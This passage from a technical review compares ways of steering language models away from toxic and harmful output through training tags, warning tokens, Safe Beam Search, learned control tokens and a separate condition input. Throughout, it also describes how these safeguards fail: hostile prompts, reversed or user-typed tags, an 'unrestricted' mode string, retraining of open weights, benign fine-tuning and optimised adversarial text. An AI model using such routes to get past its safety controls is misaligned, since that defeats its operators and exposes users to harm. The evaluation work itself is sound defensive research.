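Korbak's team also tested whether tags work as well when introduced late in pretraining. They trained models on untagged text for the first 50% or 90% of pretraining, then on tagged text for the rest. Both models were clearly more toxic than the one trained with tags throughout, and the model that switched at 90% was the most toxic.

Earlier tagging also led to lower scores in a parallel experiment on leaks of personal information. The average score was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags from the halfway point and 0.0023 with tags only near the end. Late tagging gave less protection against the search for hostile prompts.

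These results do not prove that adding tags early is better in itself, because the models with late tags also trained on less tagged text. Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary also made its output more toxic and its predictions worse at first, and the model needed about 100 million tokens of training to recover, a third of the shorter run.

The same setback may have affected Gehman's experiment. If the documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, one pass through 150,000 of them would have given the model only 150 million tokens, hardly enough to recover and then learn to use the tags.

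### PaLM 2 and web addresses

Google put toxicity tags in the training data for PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, this worked well for toxicity even though only a fraction of the pretraining data had tags. Prabhumoye's results make this plausible, because supplying the non-toxic instruction cut the toxicity probability by 44% on average even though that instruction appeared on only 3.8% of all samples and the toxic one on 3.7%.

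Gao and colleagues used web addresses instead of toxicity tags in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. Like Korbak's team, they scored 4,096 passages with Detoxify, but they supplied Wikipedia's address in place of a "good" tag. They report that this made toxic output several times less likely than with no address.

Wikipedia's address also made an ordinary model's output less toxic, since such a model learns something about web addresses from normal text. The effect was stronger in a model trained with addresses, and it remained even though the last 16 billion tokens of training had no addresses. Only about 1 document in 400 came from English Wikipedia, so a label can have a strong effect even if it is rare in the data.

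But the test used no prompts, and CTRL's Wikipedia marker had also worked best without them. It is therefore unclear how much the address would reduce toxic output when the prompt is a hostile thread.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to isolate the cause, but the results correspond well to the number and placement of the labels. The number of labels in Korbak's experiment is estimated at 25 tokens per sentence.

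| Experiment | Labels in the training data | Text under each label | When labels were added | Reduction with the non-toxic label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gehman and colleagues | about 150,000 | one document | after pretraining | 8% in toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
| Baheti and colleagues | about 240,000 | one reply | after pretraining | none in offensive replies |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 33 or 52 million | 2,000 tokens | from the start | 61% in toxicity probability, all prompts |
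| Korbak and colleagues | about 130 million | one sentence | from the start | 92% in average score, no prompt |

The experiments with weak results used less than a hundredth as many labels as the others, and added them to a model that had already learned to infer a text's tone from its words, without a tag. Prabhumoye's team varied the number of labels but always added them from the start of pretraining, and found that more labels reduced toxic output more. So the amount of labelled text matters even when the timing is the same. These experiments don't show whether starting early also helps, because none compared early and late tagging with the same number of tagged tokens.

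The mix of labels also matters, because a model needs toxic examples to learn the difference between the two tags. This may be why Li's team got little benefit on RealToxicityPrompts from tagging web text that was already filtered. In Baheti's training data, by contrast, about 40% of the examples were offensive replies.

Tagging shorter segments gives the model more information, because a choice between two tags carries at most one bit, however long the text that follows. Documents in Korbak's data averaged about 1,700 tokens, or 68 sentences, so tagging every sentence provided up to 68 bits per document, compared with at most one bit from a single tag at the top. Labels are also more accurate on shorter segments. Prabhumoye's team found a similar effect with filtering, which lowered the toxicity probability by 16% when applied to samples and by 4.6% when applied to whole documents. Still,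 their labels worked well even though each covered 2,000 tokens, so using many labels can partly make up for labeling longer segments.

The results differ partly because some tests were harder than others. Korbak's 92% is for passages generated without a prompt, where Gehman's tags also worked best. Prabhumoye's 61% is an average over all prompts, more than three quarters of which are harmless, so the effect on toxic prompts could be much smaller. Every thread in Baheti's test ended in an offensive remark. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences, because Korbak's tags still helped a great deal against prompts chosen to defeat them, while Gehman's had little effect even on harmless prompts.

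Model size explains even less, since the strongest result came from a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the one in Gehman's experiment. In Prabhumoye's experiment, larger models did slightly better, with reductions for instructions rising from 60% to 63.5% to 69.5% as size increased. That is encouraging, but the largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Neither Prabhumoye's team nor Korbak's turned its tagged models into assistants before measuring toxicity.

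How far the reductions can be trusted depends partly on the classifier that scored the output. Korbak's team used Detoxify both to assign the tags and to score the output, and Prabhumoye's team used Perspective for both, so neither team's tests could detect insults that its classifier missed. Korbak's team also chose its tagging threshold partly by the toxicity scores of the resulting models, which gives the method a further slight advantage.

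People also judged the models in Baheti's experiment, which gives some idea of the size of this error. With both tags, the share of offensive replies fell by 30% according to the team's classifier but by only 12% according to the human raters. Further training on safe and neutral replies reduced the share by 39% according to the classifier and 29% according to the raters. The tagged model's apparent improvement shrank much more under human judgement, though with 250 threads both estimates are rough.

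Gao's test avoids this problem because Detoxify scored the output but did not assign the web addresses used as labels. Its large reduction suggests that labels can lower toxicity even when they don't come from the classifier that scores the output. It does not show how much of Korbak's 92% reduction would remain if people rated the passages. Neither Korbak's team nor Prabhumoye's had human raters check for the veiled insults that a tagged model would probably still produce.

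## Whether tags hold under hostile prompts and further training

A model trained with toxicity tags can still write toxic text because it has learned to predict such text after a "bad" tag. The "good" tag makes toxic text unlikely, but an operator can omit the tag or send the wrong one, a hostile prompt can outweigh it, and further training can weaken its effect.

### Missing and reversed tags

In the earlier example, the classifier catches 90% of toxic segments, so out of 10,000 continuations in the neutral context, 180 toxic and 98 clean ones get a "bad" tag. If someone supplies that tag, 65% of what the ideal tagged model writes will be toxic.

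| Tag supplied | Toxic share, neutral context | Toxic share, hostile context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good" | 0.2% | 9% |
| None | 2% | 50% |
| "Bad" | 65% | 99% |

The "bad" tag multiplies the odds of toxic text by r/f, where r and f are again the shares of toxic and clean segments that the classifier flags. Here that factor is 90, while the "good" tag only cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were. A classifier that flagged fewer clean segments would make the "bad" tag's factor larger.

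Sending the wrong tag is therefore much worse than sending none. If a software fault dropped the tag from 1% of neutral requests, the share of toxic outputs across all neutral requests would rise only from 0.21% to 0.22%. If the fault instead put a "bad" tag on those requests, the share would rise to 0.85%, about four times the original rate.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, found a similar pattern in a real model. They had Qwen3-8B, an open assistant from Alibaba, write three replies to each of about 11,000 prompts: a safe and constructive one, an unrestricted one and a refusal. They then fine-tuned the same model on these replies, with a different random string of characters in the system prompt for each kind of reply. The strings work as tags, and the operator chooses one for each request. The table gives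 the average results on five English test collections, which consist mostly of harmful requests.

| String supplied | Safe and constructive replies | Refusals | Unsafe replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unrestricted | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

The unrestricted string is for the developer's own safety testing. Its 67.8% is a slight understatement, because one of the collections also contains harmless requests, which a model can answer safely in any mode.

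For missing and invalid strings, the team reports a combined score for a version of the model trained on English and Chinese data. A constructive reply earns full marks, a refusal half marks and an unsafe reply nothing, so the score is

1 − u − q/2,

where u is the share of unsafe replies and q the share of refusals. The unsafe share therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the score. On the English collections, the model scored 97.5% with the safe string, 94.0% without a system prompt and 90.8% with a random string. At most 6.0% of its replies were unsafe when the string was missing, and at most 9.2% when it was invalid.

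Losing the tag did little damage, probably because Qwen3-8B had already had safety training. A base model pretrained with tags has no such training to limit the damage. Without the non-toxic instruction, for example, Prabhumoye's models were only slightly less toxic than untreated ones.

### Who controls the tag

On a hosted service, users send text to the model but have no access to its weights. The operator's software can add the "good" tag to every request and check each reply before the user receives it. It also has to stop users from typing their own tags. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 openly available chat tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, and found that by default all of them could convert typed text into real control tokens.

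Even if the operator controls the tag perfectly, users write much of the context. Korbak's search for hostile prompts raised the average toxicity score of the tagged model's replies from 0.0011 to 0.16.

With open weights, whoever downloads the model decides which tag to use. A company that runs its own copy for customer service can supply the "good" tag and get the full benefit. Someone who wants abusive text can leave the tag out or supply the "bad" one. Keeping the "bad" tag secret would help only a little, because retraining could bring out the toxic text without it. A filtered model has no tag that brings out toxic text, but how well it resists retraining seems to depend on what the filter removed. In O'Brien's experiments, models trained on data with biological knowledge filtered out resisted relearning it for thousands of steps, while a small model trained on data filtered for harmful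 text was only slightly harder than an unfiltered one to retrain to comply with harmful requests.

Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The operator still sets the tag, but the customer's training may change how the model responds to it.

### Warning tags

A warning tag appears only in harmful training text. During generation, the software monitors the probability the model assigns to the tag as the next token, without supplying the tag itself. If that probability rises, the text is probably turning harmful.

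Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three small open assistants to produce a tag marking harmful text. They inserted the tag at a random point in each harmful reply and trained the model to predict it at or before that point. The training also kept the text after the tag close to what the original model would have written. The tag therefore gave the service a signal for blocking a reply but did not make the model more polite. The team treated a reply as harmful once the tag's probability passed a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model.

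The method requires a hosted service that checks the output. Xhonneux's team says it does not apply when users hold the weights, because they can use a harmful reply even if the model flags it. For services that offer fine-tuning, the team stored the weight changes from its own training separately, so that the operator could reapply them after a customer's training. This restored much of the lost protection in one of the models.

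In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put warning tags into the pretraining data. Two classifiers scored each text for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score. In texts it identified as unsafe, the team inserted the tag at random, at about 5% of the token positions. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The scores cover many kinds of harm, including violence and fraud, so the tag marks much more than rude language.

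If a model has learned such data perfectly, the probability of the tag as the next token is

P(tag | x_<t) = 0.05 × P(harmful | x_<t).

A tag probability of 4% would then mean an 80% chance that the text is harmful. The second factor is the model's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful, which a hostile prompt raises in the mixture formula. An ordinary model makes a similar estimate internally, but the warning tag lets software read it from the output.

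Harmful training text contains tags but generated text does not, so each token without a tag before it multiplies the odds that the text is harmful by 0.95. After 100 such tokens the factor is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, which cancels the effect of roughly one hostile phrase in the earlier example. An ideal model's tag probability would therefore fall over a long reply, and an alarm with a fixed threshold would become less sensitive. Comparing candidates of the same length avoids this problem, because the factor is the same for all of them.

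### Choosing continuations by their tag probability

Maini's team uses the tag in a decoding method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, called beams, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check before the last of these steps:

1. Extend each of the k current beams with its N most probable next tokens, which gives k × N candidates.
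2. For each candidate, run the model one token further and record the probability of the warning tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the other half, keep the k candidates with the highest overall probability, and start again.

At the end, the software returns the most probable remaining reply. For an invented example, take the opening "The new referee is", with two beams and four candidates:

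| Next word | Probability of the candidate | Probability of the warning tag next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| useless | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| blind | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| young | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| local | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "useless" and "blind". Safe Beam Search discards both and continues with "young" and "local", although they are less probable.

The method always discards half of the candidates, even when all of them are harmless. If all four words were insults, it would still keep two. It therefore works only if the model's most probable continuations include a civil one, which they may not in a very hostile thread.

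This search also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run on all k × N candidates (N next tokens for each of k beams) instead of only the k that ordinary beam search keeps. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 10 beams, so even five next tokens per beam would mean 50 runs for each token of the reply. Sometimes the model writes the warning tag itself, in which case the software stops and the service can send a standard refusal.

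### Results after benign fine-tuning

Maini's team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web-based data. In the most elaborate version, another language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the harm. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The team turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those dialogues into articles it calls moral education.

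All models then received the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals. Afterwards they all refused most harmful requests, with only small differences between them. The team next fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and tested them again with harmful requests from four public collections. This benign fine-tuning made some models much less safe, as Qi's experiments had suggested.

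| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |
| Standard pretraining, with tags only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

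Training on only the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often than training on raw data. Maini's team suggests that a model without examples of harmful text has not learned how to respond to it. This agrees with Longpre's finding that toxicity filters weaken a model's ability to recognise toxic text, since a model that does not recognise a harmful request will probably answer it like any other. But a difference of five percentage points between two small models is modest evidence. The result also concerns compliance, so it does not contradict the experiments in which filtering reduced toxic wording.

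The drop from 20.0% to about 8% comes from the tags and the decoding method together. The step-by-step comparison does not include a tagged model with ordinary sampling, so the drop cannot be attributed to the tags alone. It also does not include ordinary beam search, which looks for the most probable reply. After training on refusals, that reply may more often be a refusal, even without tags.

The changes to the data account for a larger part of the improvement. Rewriting, refusals and moral education lowered the rate by about 19 points compared with raw data. They had little effect on general ability, as the average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with all of these changes.

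Maini's team argues from the 30% result that tags must be added early. Comparing it with 8% probably exaggerates the benefit of timing, though, because the paper describes the late-tagged model's pretraining as standard, which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points, or 23%, compared with the raw-data model. Early tags with Safe Beam Search still did better, lowering it by 12 points, or 60%, from a lower starting rate.

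The team also put warning tags on a tenth of the harmful examples used for instruction training, so that the model would continue to use the tags correctly. If developers add tags only in pretraining, the tags' effect may fade during post-training. These tests measured only compliance with harmful requests, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on mathematics would weaken a "good" tag's effect on insults.

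### When to introduce the tags

Sam and colleagues, who all also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, varied when they introduced the tags, rewritten pages and refusals. They used the same kind of 1.7-billion-parameter model and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Some models trained with this material from the beginning, others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one group trained only on safe text throughout. The team tested each with ordinary sampling and with Safe Beam Search.

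| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, Safe Beam Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| With adversarial text optimised against each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Introducing the tag early in training helped Safe Beam Search in the first three tests. The method depends on accurate tag probabilities, which should improve with more training on the tag. Korbak's "good" tags also worked best when used from the beginning of pretraining, which is consistent with this result because both methods use the tag during generation.

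With ordinary sampling, the tag does not select anything, and starting training with a short period of safe text often gave better results. Sam's team suggests that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it trains on harmful subjects, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Training on safe text throughout produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, and it was also a poor choice in Maini's study.

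Linear probes give some evidence that early tags improve a model's internal distinction between safe and harmful text. The probes separated the two most accurately in models trained with tags from the start. Starting early without tags helped only slightly. However, the models tagged from the start were not the most resistant to optimised adversarial text when using Safe Beam Search, so a distinction that is clear on ordinary web pages may be less reliable under attack.

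Introducing tags early in training did not make the models noticeably less capable. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the highest came from the earliest start. With Safe Beam Search, models that had trained with tags from the start refused harmless requests slightly more often, but more of their other replies were helpful.

The study cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. A model that gets the changed data from the start trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that gets it 60% of the way through training does so for only 240 billion. Sam's team notes that more of this data did not always make a model safer, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. But the team appears to have repeated its measurements of attack success only to account for random sampling, without repeating pretraining, so chance differences between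 the models could also have produced some of the pattern.

### Learned tags for a frozen model

A developer can also add tags without changing the model's weights. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a few control tokens for each subject an operator might want to block, such as alcohol or betting. Each token is a list of numbers that the software places before the user's request, and training adjusts only those numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the five tokens for each subject contained about 20,500 numbers in total.

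Training aims to make the model refuse requests on blocked subjects. For any other request x, the tokens z should change the output as little as possible, so training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(y | x) and P(y | z, x), the probabilities of a reply y without and with the tokens. This reduces unnecessary refusals.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with one subject blocked and with four blocked at once. Unnecessary refusals are refusals of requests outside the blocked subjects.

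| Method | Correct refusals, one subject | Unnecessary refusals, one subject | Correct refusals, four subjects | Unnecessary refusals, four subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Five learned tokens per subject | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Written instructions became much less reliable as the number of subjects grew, while the learned tokens did not. The tokens also hardly affected the model's MMLU score, which was 55.2% without them and 55.1% with them.

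An operator of a hosted service could add or remove such rules for different customers without retraining the model. But because the weights don't change, removing the tokens restores everything the original model could write. These figures are also limited to requests about particular subjects, written in the style of ordinary users. An insult can occur in a conversation about any subject, so results for a tag that recognises betting by its topic may not apply to a tag that has to prevent contempt.

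### A condition outside the prompt

In all these methods except the two warning tags, the condition enters through the same input as the user's text, so a long hostile prompt may outweigh a short tag. Castillo and colleagues tried to protect the condition by giving it a separate input. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has an encoder that processes the conditions and a decoder that writes the text. Information passes from the encoder to the decoder but not back, so a prompt cannot change how the model represents the operator's conditions.

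The conditions come from 844 groups of features that a sparse autoencoder found in another model. During training, the encoder receives some of the features present in the next segment and some that are absent. During generation, the model itself predicts suitable features for each new segment, and the operator can mix in others.

To test this, the team steered models towards 50 concepts. A language model scored how strongly each concept appeared in the replies, from 0 to 2. An automatic search then looked for text to add to the user's request that would remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained.

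| Model | How the model received the concept | Score left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mancelle-3B | separate input, from examples | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | separate input, from a one-sentence description | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow such instructions | written instruction | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow such lists | list of features in the prompt | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | written instruction | 26% |
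| SmolLM3-3B | written instruction | 19% |

In this test, training a model to follow the conditions may have mattered more than where it received them. Pythia received its conditions in the prompt and still kept 85% or 73% after some extra fine-tuning, so the gap between 92% and the last two rows is weaker evidence for a separate input than it looks.

The difference was clearer with a stronger attacker, which learned from its earlier attempts. It removed 2 of 37 concepts (5%) from Mancelle-3B, which receives them through a separate input, but 21 of 47 (45%) from Pythia with written instructions and 11 of 33 (33%) from Pythia with feature lists, which resemble tags most closely.

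Pythia and Mancelle-3B also differ in their pretraining, so the team compared two models of about 400 million parameters that had the same training data and recipe, but only one had the separate input. That model's concept scores after the prompt attacks were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the best method for the other model never scored above 0.83. This is the best evidence that the separate input itself helps, though it comes only from very small models.

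None of this shows how well the design would prevent toxic text. The concepts were general, and the attacker tried to remove something the operator wanted in the reply. With toxicity, the attacker or the thread supplies something the operator wants to keep out. Even when the condition reaches the model intact, the model can give more weight to the hostile words in the prompt, because the decoder uses both.

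The model predicts some of its own conditions from the text so far, and Castillo's team acknowledges that a carefully constructed prompt might also influence the separate input this way, though it expects this to require access to the model's internals. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on an average of standard tests, which the team attributes to repeating the training data nearly ten times. The repetition reduced the amount of text that needed labelling. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

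Directly changing the model's activations weakened the conditions about as much as it weakened other steering methods. An input separate from the prompt can therefore help the operator of a hosted service, whose users can only write prompts, but it gives little protection once someone has the weights.
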